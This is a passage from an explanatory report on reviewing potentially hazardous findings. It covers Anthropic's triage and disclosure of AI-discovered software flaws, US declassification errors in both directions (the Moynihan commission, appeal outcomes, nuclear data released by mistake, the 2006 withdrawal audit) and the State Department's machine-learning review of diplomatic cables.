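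Anthropic's comparison with the outside firms looks much better, with the firms choosing the same severity band as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. But it covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting critical and high flaws, so flaws that the firms downgraded may often be missing. The May figures suggest that this matters, because of the genuine flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers then kept only 69% in those bands, against 96% in the November comparison. The firms also worked on findings that already carried Claude's rating, which may have influenced theirs.

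For a custodian, an overrated finding wastes a reviewer's time, while an underrated one may wait at the back of a three-year queue. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude rated 438 findings medium or low, and the firms moved 38 of them (about 9%) up to high or critical. The true share may be lower, because flaws that the firms upgrade are more likely to enter the ledger. Still, of the 189 flaws that the firms considered critical, Claude had rated five medium or low.

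### Maintainers ask for a slower pace

Faster review would move much of the queue to the maintainers. By November the firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Duplicates explain some of the difference, and Anthropic also says it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

Maintainers were already struggling before the Anthropic reports arrived, as Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described in March. By May, several had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A high-severity or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's policy is now to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already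 exploiting.

The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. This may partly be because many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic also attributes the number acknowledged to the volume maintainers face. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6%. Anthropic may miss some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them.

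For at least some projects, report quality is no longer the main complaint. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but told Anthropic that its reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Good reports still take time to act on. Companies that used Anthropic's commercial scanner patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source projects did in months. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers.

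In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for its Claude models to organizations that help maintainers, SecurityWeek reports. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches or sort reports, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a patch is safe. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke other code.

Slowing the reports down is also risky. Garrity found that 18 flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Some of the people who fixed those flaws may have found them independently, and an attacker could do the same. Keeping a finding secret protects people only until someone else discovers it too, and capable models are making that easier.

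### A flaw has an owner and usually a fix

A custodian of scientific findings would also receive AI output faster than people could review it, but it would lack much of what makes Anthropic's process work. When a security firm confirms a software flaw, it can usually tell someone who can fix it, and the secrecy can then end. If an AI discovered an easier way to make a nerve agent, the custodian could warn suppliers of the ingredients or give governments time to prepare, but the method would still work afterwards, so disclosing it after 90 days would only postpone the harm.

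Some findings fall between these cases. The fix for a fast attack on a widely used cipher is to replace the cipher, but thousands of organizations would have to do it, and some would take years. Anthropic's policy makes some allowance for flaws that affect many projects at once by aiming to notify everyone affected before publication.

Reviewers of scientific findings would also have a different job. Almost every real software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, so Anthropic can keep all of them secret by default and ask the firms whether each one is real and how serious it is. A working attack often proves at once that a flaw is real. Most scientific findings are harmless, so secrecy by default would not suit them. Reviewers would have to pick out the few dangerous ones, often without any safe test. For example, nobody should make a pathogen to find out whether a predicted mutation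 helps it spread.

The direct route, in which Anthropic can send an unreviewed flaw to the software's maintainers, would be the hardest to copy for scientific findings. Maintainers already have the code and want it to be safe, and if the report is wrong, they only lose some time. A custodian with an unreviewed virology finding has no obvious equivalent, because the people best able to judge it are other virologists, who are also best able to misuse it.

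## How human reviewers err: withholding too much and releasing too much

Reviewers of software flaws rarely have to separate dangerous from harmless information, but US officials who review secret records have done so for decades. There is evidence that they make both errors. They have kept records secret for no good reason and put nuclear weapons data on shelves open to the public.

### The Moynihan commission

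In 1994, Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its main task was to recommend ways to classify less information and so protect the real secrets better. Its twelve members included John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, and a former head of the agency that runs US spy satellites (Relyea, *Managing Secrecy*, 1998).

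The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) concluded that the government's secrecy system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well." Some of the commission's members had spent years guarding secrets.

The Moynihan Commission's staff asked agencies how many classified pages they held that were at least 25 years old. The commission's chapter on declassification, *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, puts the total at over 1.5 billion. Agencies planned to review about 719 million of these pages under a new presidential order, and the commission concluded that the agencies were exempting the rest, more than three quarters of a billion, from automatic release.

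The agency-by-agency figures don't support that conclusion. The Navy, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency together held 566 million pages, but the commission had no figure for how many they planned to review, so its total in effect counts them as planning to review none. The agencies for which it had both figures were exempting about 295 million pages, or 29% of what they held.

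The page counts were rough because agencies had mostly counted file boxes. Some boxes contained a single classified document. Others contained shoes, drug samples and, in one case, a mock hand grenade.

The commission also compared the costs of different kinds of review. The last column of the table applies each cost to the 719 million pages that agencies planned to review.

| Method | Cost per page | Cost of 719 million pages |
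| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading line by line | $1 or more | $719 million or more |
| Sampling (National Archives, 1992) | about 7 cents | about $50 million |
| Opening whole file groups under a 1994 order | less than 0.04 cents | less than $290,000 |

In the cheapest method, archivists and agencies identified the file groups that contained highly sensitive material, withheld those and opened the other 40 million pages. The commission knew of no sign that anything sensitive had been released. This is weak evidence that nothing was, because the Energy Department only began searching opened files for nuclear secrets in 1999.

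The commission mainly criticized officials for claiming to practice risk management while usually practicing risk avoidance. A reviewer who manages risk asks what harm would probably follow from release and accepts a small chance of a small harm, while one who avoids risk withholds whenever harm is conceivable. The commission accepted that no risk is tolerable for some secrets, such as information that would help another country build nuclear weapons, but it objected to officials treating a decades-old analysis of a foreign country's politics the same way.

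To fix this, it proposed a national declassification center at the National Archives, where trained staff would apply the agencies' guidance. The center that later worked on the Archives' backlog has much the same job. It also recommended clearer limits on the protection of intelligence "sources and methods," because agencies were using that phrase to withhold almost anything related to the subject, and called for an ombudsman in every agency who could intervene in disputes with people requesting records. The chapter *Rethinking Classification* suggested narrower categories of secrets. For example, officials could classify information about foreign relations only if disclosure would impair foreign policy.

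### Two presidential orders

President Reagan's 1982 classification order shows how easily withholding can become the default. Under earlier orders, an official who classified a document had to name a date or event after which it could be released. Reagan's order allowed a different marking, "Originating Agency's Determination Required," which set no date. By 1992, officials were putting this marking on 95% of the documents they classified.

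Officials liked the new marking because it spared them from predicting when a secret would expire, which they had complained to the commission would take a "crystal ball." The commission replied that many expiry dates are predictable, since parts of a military plan, for instance, become common knowledge once the operation has taken place. One State Department official called the marking a potential "time bomb" because the agency that wrote each document would eventually have to review it, however innocuous it was. According to Relyea, critics also complained that the order told officials to err on the side of classification.

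President Clinton's 1995 order tried to reverse the default. From 2000, the government would presume that records more than 25 years old were declassified unless an agency acted to exempt them. Clinton said large-scale declassification would no longer depend on having enough people for "a line-by-line review."

Most agencies told the commission they planned to review their records line by line anyway. Their one good reason was that descriptions of their files were often vague and sometimes wrong, so they couldn't safely clear a box by its label. They were also used to line-by-line review, and most had never processed records for release any other way.

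Progress was slow. By January 1997, agencies had declassified about 57 million pages, and the Navy and the State Department accounted for 80% of them. The Army had 270 million pages to review and had declassified none. At one meeting about the order, officials from different agencies spent much of their time discussing how to interpret its wording to avoid scheduled releases.

The people who wrote the order accepted that reviewers would make some mistakes. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, explained in its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) that the order never required anyone to review every record before release, and that its drafters expected some records to become public even though they still met the standard for secrecy. The president had accepted this risk, but many of the people carrying out his order would not.

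### Why a careful reviewer withholds too much

A simple calculation explains much of this behavior. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a finding is hazardous. Let W be the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless finding, and R the cost of wrongly releasing a hazardous one. Withholding is a mistake only if the finding is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Publishing is a mistake only if the finding is hazardous, so its expected cost is p × R. Withholding is therefore the cheaper choice when

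p × R > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + R)

The chance of harm at which it makes sense to withhold a finding depends only on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong withholding. Suppose a wrong release would do society 20 times as much harm as a wrong withholding. Society would then want the reviewer to withhold a finding when the chance of harm exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. But a wrong release could end the reviewer's career, whereas a wrong withholding will probably never be noticed. If a wrong release would be 1,000 times as bad for the reviewer as a wrong withholding, they will withhold when the chance of harm exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

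The two thresholds lead to opposite decisions about every finding whose chance of harm lies between 0.1% and 5%. Suppose 1,000 findings each have a 1% chance of being hazardous, so that on average ten are hazardous and 990 are harmless. Withholding them all produces a loss of 990, one for each harmless finding. Society assigns a loss of 20 to each hazardous finding released, so publishing them all produces a loss of 200, and society would publish. The reviewer assigns a loss of 1,000 to each, which brings the total to 10,000. Even with accurate probabilities, the reviewer therefore withholds all 1,000 findings.

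The numbers are invented, but the commission's interviews suggest that the imbalance is real. The commission found few incentives to declassify and little accountability for how agencies did it. One employee said that some officials regard people who request records as "the enemy" and see providing access as "not what we get paid for."

The same incentives can make a reviewer too lax about the worst hazards. A reviewer who approves a dangerous release can lose their job, but they can't personally bear the full harm of an epidemic. If a wrong release would harm society a million times as much as a wrong withholding, society would want a finding withheld once its chance of being dangerous reached one in a million. The reviewer, whose personal stakes are the same as before, would still publish any finding whose chance was below one in a thousand.

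Expertise doesn't remove this problem, because a reviewer with perfect estimates of p would still use the wrong threshold. The custodian would have to change what reviewers stand to lose, for example by counting wrongly withheld findings in their evaluations and by protecting those who followed the procedure but got a bad outcome anyway. The commission similarly proposed including good records management in evaluations and promotions.

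Expertise does help reviewers tell very small probabilities apart, which people are bad at. Few reviewers could say whether a finding has a 0.1% or a 1% chance of enabling an attack. A reviewer who withholds anything they can't place below 0.1% may end up withholding most of the findings in a difficult field.

Reviewers can also avoid the risks of both withholding and releasing an item by referring it to someone else. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that 90% of its product needed a referral before a final decision. Some of these referrals were surely necessary because the information belonged to other agencies. But referring an item has almost no downside for the reviewer, and the delay harms the public.

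### How much do governments overclassify?

Much of the evidence on overclassification is opinion. In 1985, a Defense Department commission led by retired general Richard Stilwell concluded that too much information appeared to be classified. It also noted that nobody had verifiable figures for how much classified material the department and its contractors produced each year. The Moynihan commission reported that many people inside the government believed the system classified too much and still failed to protect the most important secrets. These people were well placed to notice a problem, but we can't get an error rate from their impressions.

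Errors are also hard to define when the standard is so loose. One official who helped draft the 1995 order conceded that only an "unimaginative" person would fail to fit a piece of information into one of its seven categories. A reviewer can therefore classify a harmless document without breaking the rules.

Some inspection figures are easy to misread. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 classified documents. The most common was a missing list of sources, which is a paperwork mistake and doesn't mean that the document should have been public.

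The best-known evidence comes from appeals. The 1995 order created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which can overrule an agency that refuses to declassify a document. The table combines early figures from the Information Security Oversight Office, later figures from ISCAP (2019), and the office's fiscal year 2024 figures.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
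| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1996 to September 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

So the panel released more material from three quarters of the documents it decided in its first 23 years. The rate varied a good deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives an earlier running total, in which the panel had upheld agencies on 36% of 1,195 documents. It therefore upheld them on only 19% of the documents it decided between then and 2019.

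People appeal over documents they want and think they can get, so the appeal results don't show that too much is withheld from three quarters of all classified documents. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers dominates the process. These experienced requesters presumably choose promising cases.

Many of the panel's releases may not be reversals, because the agency may not have made a decision to overturn. A requester can go to the panel if an agency has not acted within a year, and LLRX reports that agencies rarely respond within that time.

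Information can also become less sensitive while an appeal is pending. In fiscal year 2024, the panel fully declassified documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961, in an appeal whose case number suggests it was filed in 2014. An official who withheld those documents ten years earlier was not necessarily wrong to do so.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the intelligence community and other parts of the government that have secrets of their own. They may uphold some refusals that an outsider would reject. If even these officials usually want to release more than the agency did, agencies probably withhold too much of what people request. We still don't know how much they over-withhold in files that nobody requests.

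The panel also rules on too few documents to deter reviewers from withholding things needlessly. It ruled on 33 in fiscal year 2024, so a reviewer who does this has little reason to expect a correction.

### Nuclear secrets on open shelves

The opposite error, releasing too much, came to light in the late 1990s, as agencies rushed to meet the deadlines in Clinton's order. Some of the files they opened contained nuclear weapons data, which falls into two legal categories. Restricted Data includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and it is legally secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. Formerly Restricted Data is still secret despite its name, and mostly concerns the military use of the weapons, such as where they were stored and how powerful they were.

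In October 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment, which requires agencies to review old records page by page for nuclear data before declassifying them, unless the records are "highly unlikely" to contain any. It also requires the Energy Department to tell Congress about nuclear data that agencies have released by mistake. Congress re-enacted the rule in December 2025. The current text, *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* in the U.S. Code, requires no report on records that agencies have wrongly withheld. Reviewers already had more to lose by releasing too much than by withholding too much, and the rule adds to that imbalance.

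The Energy Department's first report, Department of Energy (1999), covers audits of about 948,000 pages. Department staff found nuclear data in documents totaling some 14,890 pages, or 1.6% of the pages they examined. This wasn't a random sample, because the report brings together all the releases then known. The 14,890 also seems to include every page of the affected documents, even pages with nothing secret on them.

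Later reports separate the classified pages from the rest. The table takes its figures from two Department of Energy reports, the *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) and the *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). It also uses two 2006 summaries by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, one of the nineteenth report and one, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, of the twenty-second.

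| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Roughly one page in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second, December 1999 | 52 million | 40 | 1,300,000 |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | 150,000 | 115 | 1,300 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 630 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 3,400 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, probably because the department looked at different files in different ways. It didn't read every page it counted. By May 2001 its contractors had "sampled" about 200 million pages, examined about 107 million more closely and set aside about 30 million for page-by-page review, according to *Results of DoE reviews at NARA* (2001), an online summary of a *Washington Post* article.

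The overall rate therefore depends on which pages count as examined. William Burr of the National Security Archive, whom Aftergood quotes, put the total by August 2006 at 204 million pages, at a cost of nearly $22 million. He calculated that each classified page the department withdrew cost about $3,300, which implies roughly 6,700 such pages, or one in 30,000. The Information Security Oversight Office counted only about 35 million re-reviewed pages in April 2006, which would make the rate about one in 5,000. Both rates leave out any nuclear data remaining in files that the department only sampled.

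#### Why the reviewers missed it

All the releases in these reports came from agencies other than the Energy Department, and their reviewers had less reason to know what nuclear data looks like. But four of the five collections in the first report contained nuclear data with the correct secrecy markings, which anyone who read the stamps would have caught, even without knowing physics. The agencies had presumably released those files without looking at every page.

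Misleading markings also caused trouble. In the twenty-fifth report, 307 of the 515 documents (60%) had the wrong markings, and a reviewer who trusted the stamps could easily have missed those documents. More reading would have caught the properly marked documents, but catching the others required reviewers who could recognize nuclear data without a label.

By November 1999 the department had trained more than 860 reviewers from other agencies and increased its own team at the National Archives from 15 people to 44. Its staff had also stopped the release of about 2,250 documents that agencies had improperly declassified.

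#### Did anyone use the data?

We have little evidence that the mistakes did any harm. In its first report, the Energy Department had compelling evidence of only one case in which a researcher had obtained and used the information. That case concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not how to build a bomb. In its second report, the department had no direct evidence that anyone had used the documents, which had been public for one to four years.

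This is less reassuring than it sounds, because harmful uses were the ones the department was least likely to detect. A historian who finds something in an archive usually publishes it and cites the file, but someone working on a secret weapons program would do neither.

The releases also varied in how dangerous they were. Aftergood notes that the most common kind concerned the locations of old weapons depots. Other documents covered the dimensions of nuclear material, detonation systems and ways of boosting an explosion. The department argued that old designs are especially valuable to a country or terrorist group seeking its first weapon, since they are simpler to build. That seems right, and it means that some technical secrets don't become safer with age, contrary to the usual assumption.

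Whether the search was worth $3,300 a page depends on which pages it removed. The price looks low for removing bomb designs, but it's hard to see how the government benefited from removing the location of a depot that closed decades ago. Burr found the search for design information understandable, but thought better guidelines would have kept the department from impounding documents with little or no sensitivity.

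Correcting a wrong release can also cause harmless material to be withheld. *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes one search in which the department's reviewers found nine pages to restrict among 2.5 million. The pages were on microfilm, and to secure them the department withdrew seven reels that also held 2,100 harmless pages.

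### The 2006 audit

Other agencies besides the Energy Department also reconsidered records that were already public. Between 1999 and 2006, agencies and the National Archives carried out ten separate re-reviews and removed at least 25,315 records from the shelves. After the researcher Matthew Aid noticed that documents were disappearing and complained, the Information Security Oversight Office audited the withdrawals. The audit offers a rare look at both errors in the same set of records.

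The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, which means that somebody had been wrong to release them or at least had released them too early. Another 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12% were questionable. These are averages over five very different re-reviews:

| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Sample | Properly classified | Questionable | Wrongly withdrawn |
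| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, records found online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24% figure overstates how often the agencies were wrong. The auditors pooled their samples without allowing for the size of each re-review, and the Air Force accounts for 80% of the withdrawn records in the table but only 30% of the sample. If we weight each re-review by the number of records it removed, about 12% of the records were wrongly withdrawn, 17% were questionable and 71% were properly classified.

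The emergency agency's records also distort the average. The auditors counted all 134 of them as wrongly withdrawn because the agency had broken a rule against reclassifying records it had properly released, though they noted that some might still have met the standard for secrecy. Leaving those records out reduces the unweighted figure from 24% to 15%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) in effect treats the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government, which is more than the sample can support. Agencies looked for these records because they suspected a mistake, and most classified documents have never been through anything similar. The audit is better evidence of how agencies react after they discover a wrong release.

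#### Decoys and names

The CIA's treatment of 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files is the clearest example of that reaction. An agency reviewer and the National Archives had misunderstood each other, so the Archives released some records that the State Department and the CIA had meant to withhold, and withheld some that they had meant to release.

The CIA then went through the boxes several times, searching more broadly each time. It first identified about half of the records it would eventually remove. Its reviewers proposed to classify less than 1% of those in full and 68% in part, and to release the other 32%. In the end the CIA withheld all of them, along with a roughly equal number of unclassified records. It removed the unclassified records to disguise which secrets it was trying to protect.

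This had a logic, since an adversary who sees a gap on a shelf knows where to look. A custodian could hide its dangerous findings the same way, by withholding some harmless ones with them. But that means deliberately withholding too much, and in this case outsiders noticed the missing records anyway.

Reviewers had no such excuse for other withdrawals. They removed some records for containing the word "intelligence," even though the records did not mention the CIA. They removed others, often about 50 years after the event, because a CIA official's name was on the list of recipients. In one re-review, almost all of those cases involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of them.

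Withdrawing a record often achieved little. The CIA began its search for records found online after discovering that a researcher's collection of declassified documents was available on the internet. It removed 254 records from the National Archives but could not recall the copies already online.

#### When the reviewers disagree

The audit also shows that reviewers' errors are hard to measure. Staff at the Kennedy Library had flagged 405 records that they thought they might not have the authority to release. Other agencies later decided on 399 of these and cleared 319 of them (80%) for release in full. But the auditors judged that 98% of the records in their Kennedy sample were properly classified.

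The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Only about half of the 405 records had left the shelves, and the auditors' sample included records from other collections. An agency may also choose to release a record that the rules allow it to withhold. Still, the gap is large enough to raise doubts about what an error rate means here. The rate compares one group of officials' judgments with another's, and neither group knows what would happen if the record became public.

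The right answer also changed over time. The Air Force's guide to what was secret went through several revisions, and each allowed more declassification. The auditors sometimes judged a withdrawal wrong under the latest version when it might have been right under the version the reviewers had used.

### How far state secrets resemble scientific hazards

Government reviewers and hazard reviewers both must weigh a visible benefit against a harm that may never happen. But governments keep some secrets for reasons that don't apply to scientific findings. An intelligence report may be secret only because its contents would reveal who supplied them. Some of the nuclear data was secret partly because releasing it could damage relations with countries where the United States had stationed weapons.

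Officials may also withhold records to avoid embarrassment. The commission said this suspicion was widespread, and that agencies that release only a few documents about an event can appear to be justifying themselves. The figures on appeals and withdrawals don't separate embarrassment from excessive caution. A custodian reviewing a new molecule would have no embarrassment to avoid, so if embarrassment explains much of overclassification, the government's record overstates how much a custodian would over-withhold.

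A custodian would have other motives just as far from the public interest. It might withhold a finding it hoped to sell and claim that the finding was hazardous. Perhaps more often, it would want to publish. OpenAI gained a great deal of attention from its October release, and a reviewer who delayed such a release would have to explain why. Suppose the personal consequences of wrongly withholding a finding grow until a wrong release is only five times as bad for the reviewer. The reviewer's threshold for withholding becomes 1/6, or about 17%, and the reviewer would publish findings that society, with a threshold of 5%, would withhold. The same formula that explains why governments overclassify would then predict that a company withholds too little.

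The nuclear records are the closest match to scientific hazards. They are dangerous because of what a reader could do with the information, regardless of who wrote them, and for weapon designs that danger may last for decades. Hazardous pages were also very rare in most of the files, as hazardous findings probably would be. The reviewers who let them through were experienced with secret records, but many weren't nuclear specialists.

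Even so, the Energy Department could train those reviewers because it already knew which facts about nuclear weapons were dangerous, and many of the pages carried a stamp. A custodian's staff reviewing a new finding would often have neither that knowledge nor a stamp to help them.

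## Training a machine to review: the State Department's diplomatic cables

The Energy Department trained people to recognize sensitive pages, and the State Department has since trained a program to review diplomatic cables, using decisions its own reviewers had already made. This is the best-documented case of automated review, in which a program scores items or decides on them, with or without a person confirming the result.

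The records were diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and US embassies. Each year reviewers went through all the cables about to turn 25, clicking "declassify" over and over, because of the 25-year deadline for exempting records. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the trial, said that 98% to 99% of the records were declassified, according to the transcript of the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He wondered why the department spent so much labor on them.

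Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review program, wrote in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association that his staff reviewed more than 100,000 cables a year and would have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

### Scores and cutoffs

From October 2022 to January 2023, five data scientists trained a model on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then tested it on the 1997 cables, which people had reviewed in 2022. The first results matched the reviewers' decisions only 50% to 60% of the time. Some of the odd results came from badly structured data rather than the content of the cables. Stein admitted that the team had assumed the earlier human decisions were perfect, which he called a risk.

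The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means that the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means that it resembles those they kept secret. The score doesn't estimate how much harm a release would do. Two cutoffs turn it into one of three outputs:

- Release: the score is below the lower cutoff.
- Withhold: the score is above the upper cutoff.
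- Unsure: the score is between the two, and a person decides.

Raising the lower cutoff saves more labor because the model releases more cables, but some of the extra cables will be sensitive. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) illustrates the method with cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90, but the lower cutoff in the 1997 test was 0.01, so the model released only cables that scored almost zero.

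### The test on the 1997 cables

The table compares the model's outputs with reviewers' earlier decisions on the same 78,023 cables. The State Department published most of these figures. The split of the "unsure" cables follows from the department's statement that reviewers had withheld 3.47% of the whole set.

| Model's output | Cables | Reviewers had released | Reviewers had withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
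| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Unsure | 28,433 | about 26,800 | about 1,640 |
| Withhold | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,300 | about 2,700 |

The model was right about 99.3% of the cables it would have released and 81.4% of those it would have withheld. Charlston called it "overprotective" by design, and a member of the advisory committee also concluded from the error rates that it leaned toward protecting information.

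The counts suggest that the model erred toward release. It put 346 sensitive cables in the release group, about 13% of all the sensitive ones, and 164 harmless cables in the withhold group, about 0.2% of all the harmless ones. The error rate for withheld cables looks bad mainly because the model withheld so few.

### The 1998 cables

In March 2023 the department began using the model on cables that nobody had yet reviewed. Reviewers first read a sample of the 1998 cables and decided which to release, and the data scientists retrained the model on those decisions to reflect new topics and current sensitivities. The model then scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 (60%) for release and 1,427 (1%) for withholding, and could not confidently classify the other 47,218 (39%).

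Reviewers then read all 1,427 cables that the model would have withheld and an audit sample of those it would have released. (An audit sample is a random selection of decided items that people review to estimate the error rate.) The data scientists then retrained the model again. It now marked 91% of the cables for release and only 8% as uncertain, partly because people had been working through the uncertain cables in the meantime. Reviewers then did a second check.

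Department staff reported the results of both checks in a poster (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*). The expected rates for the first check match the model's performance on the 1997 cables.

| Check | Model's output | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Release | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
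| First | Withhold | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second | Release | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Second | Withhold | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

Stehle and colleagues attribute the apparent model failure in the last row to the reviewers, who had misinterpreted the guidance on declassification. They say the problem stopped after the department reinforced its policy with the reviewers. The reviewers had wanted to release about 170 of the 405 cables, so their mistake was probably to release too much. The department might not have noticed the mistake without the model's predictions to compare against.

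But this explanation also weakens the best result in the table. If the same reviewers checked the 2,037 releases and were too willing to release cables, they would have missed some of the model's mistakes, and the 99.5% would be too high. Stehle and colleagues don't say whether anyone checked those 2,037 cables again after the correction.

By the end of the review, the department had declassified 98% of the 1998 cables and withheld 2%. It accepted the model's decision to release 80% of the cables, and people decided the other 20%, including every cable that was withheld.

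This arrangement is much better at preventing cables from being wrongly withheld than from being wrongly released. A person confirms every decision to keep a cable secret, but no one at this stage reads most of the roughly 97,000 cables released based on the model's classification. That suits a law that makes release the default after 25 years. A custodian worried about dangerous findings would want roughly the reverse, with people confirming the releases, but this would save very little labor because almost all findings would be released.

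### Would releasing everything have done as well?

In its 2023 report on information requests, the department said the model's reviews were "97%-99% in agreement" with human reviews. Stein repeated the figure in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records*, part of a series funded by Microsoft's federal business. Federal News Network described the model as 97% as accurate as humans. That is a different claim, because nobody had measured how accurate the humans were.

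Even as a measure of agreement, the figure means little without a comparison. Since 98% of the 1998 cables were releasable, a program that released every cable would also have agreed with the final decisions 98% of the time.

The department knew about this problem. Its slide on the 1997 test lists the model's agreement as 98.97% and the baseline for declassifying everything as 96.53%. The department's chief data scientist told the advisory committee that the model had reached "around 96%", so she may have read out the baseline by mistake.

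The slide's comparison still slightly favors the model. The 98.97% covers only the 49,590 cables the model decided, while the 96.53% also covers the harder ones it left to people. On the cables the model decided, releasing everything would have agreed with reviewers 97.9% of the time. The model therefore made 510 errors where releasing everything would have made 1,065, an improvement that is hard to see from the 98.97% alone.

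The share of sensitive cables that the whole process misses is a more useful measure. For 100,000 cables in the same proportions as the 1998 review, the department would accept 80,000 releases from the model, and people would withhold 2,000 of the other 20,000. Reviewers disputed 0.5% of the model's releases in the second check, which would be 400 of the 80,000. If all 400 should have stayed secret, the process would have missed 400 of 2,400 sensitive cables, or one in six.

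This is only an illustration, because it mixes a disagreement rate from a trial check of the model with totals from the completed live review. But the result is not far from the one in eight in the 1997 test, which doesn't mix figures this way.

The next table compares this process with simpler ones on the same 100,000 cables. It assumes that people make no mistakes about the cables they read.

| Process | Cables people read | Sensitive cables released | Agreement with a full human review |
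| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | 0 | 2,400 | 97.6% |
| Read 20,000 at random, release the rest | 20,000 | 1,920 | 98.1% |
| Read the 20,000 that the model doesn't release | 20,000 | 400 | 99.6% |
| Read everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100% |

Agreement hardly changes from row to row because most cables are harmless, as happens with any rare hazard, but the number of sensitive cables released changes greatly. When the model chooses which cables people read, they find 2,000 sensitive ones, compared with 480 when they read the same number of cables at random. This is better evidence for the tool than the 97% to 99% agreement that the department advertises.

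The figure of 400 is very uncertain because it comes from about ten disputed cables in a sample of 2,037. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.9%, which would mean 190 to 720 missed cables, or between one in twelve and one in four of the sensitive ones. Stehle and colleagues put the accuracy of the accepted decisions at 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. At 98%, the model would wrongly release 1,600 of the 80,000 cables, almost as many as human reviewers withheld.

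Not all of these mistakes would have reached the public. The department runs further checks for highly sensitive material and planned a final scrub before posting cables online. It also made decisions only about its own secrets, and another agency with an interest in a cable could still object. But Stein said that the model was not very good at identifying cables that needed referral to other agencies, because its training data included relatively few examples.

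Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor on the advisory committee, supported the project but pointed out that a 2% error rate on a million documents means 20,000 errors. He asked what Stein would say when one of them became a newspaper story. Stein answered that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the department should "just not release anything". That reply is reasonable for 25-year-old cables, most of which would do limited harm, but it would be much less convincing for findings about pathogens, where one wrong release could outweigh the benefit of thousands of right ones.

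### What the department gained

The department's main argument for the tool is the labor it saves. People had to review about 24,000 of the 1998 cables instead of 121,536, and the annual review now takes 20 weeks. Charlston had earlier put the saving at more than 60%, even after counting the data scientists' time. Stein said the same number of staff could now take on work that had stalled, and he expected the department to avoid millions of dollars in costs.

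The public also got some cables sooner. Federal News Network reported in October 2023 that the department had posted dozens of late-1997 cables that nobody had requested, including one about Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela.

An 80% reduction in manual review would not be enough for every custodian. In the earlier example of 10,000 findings a month, it would leave 2,000 for a staff who can review 350. The backlog would still grow by 1,650 a month, down from 9,650.

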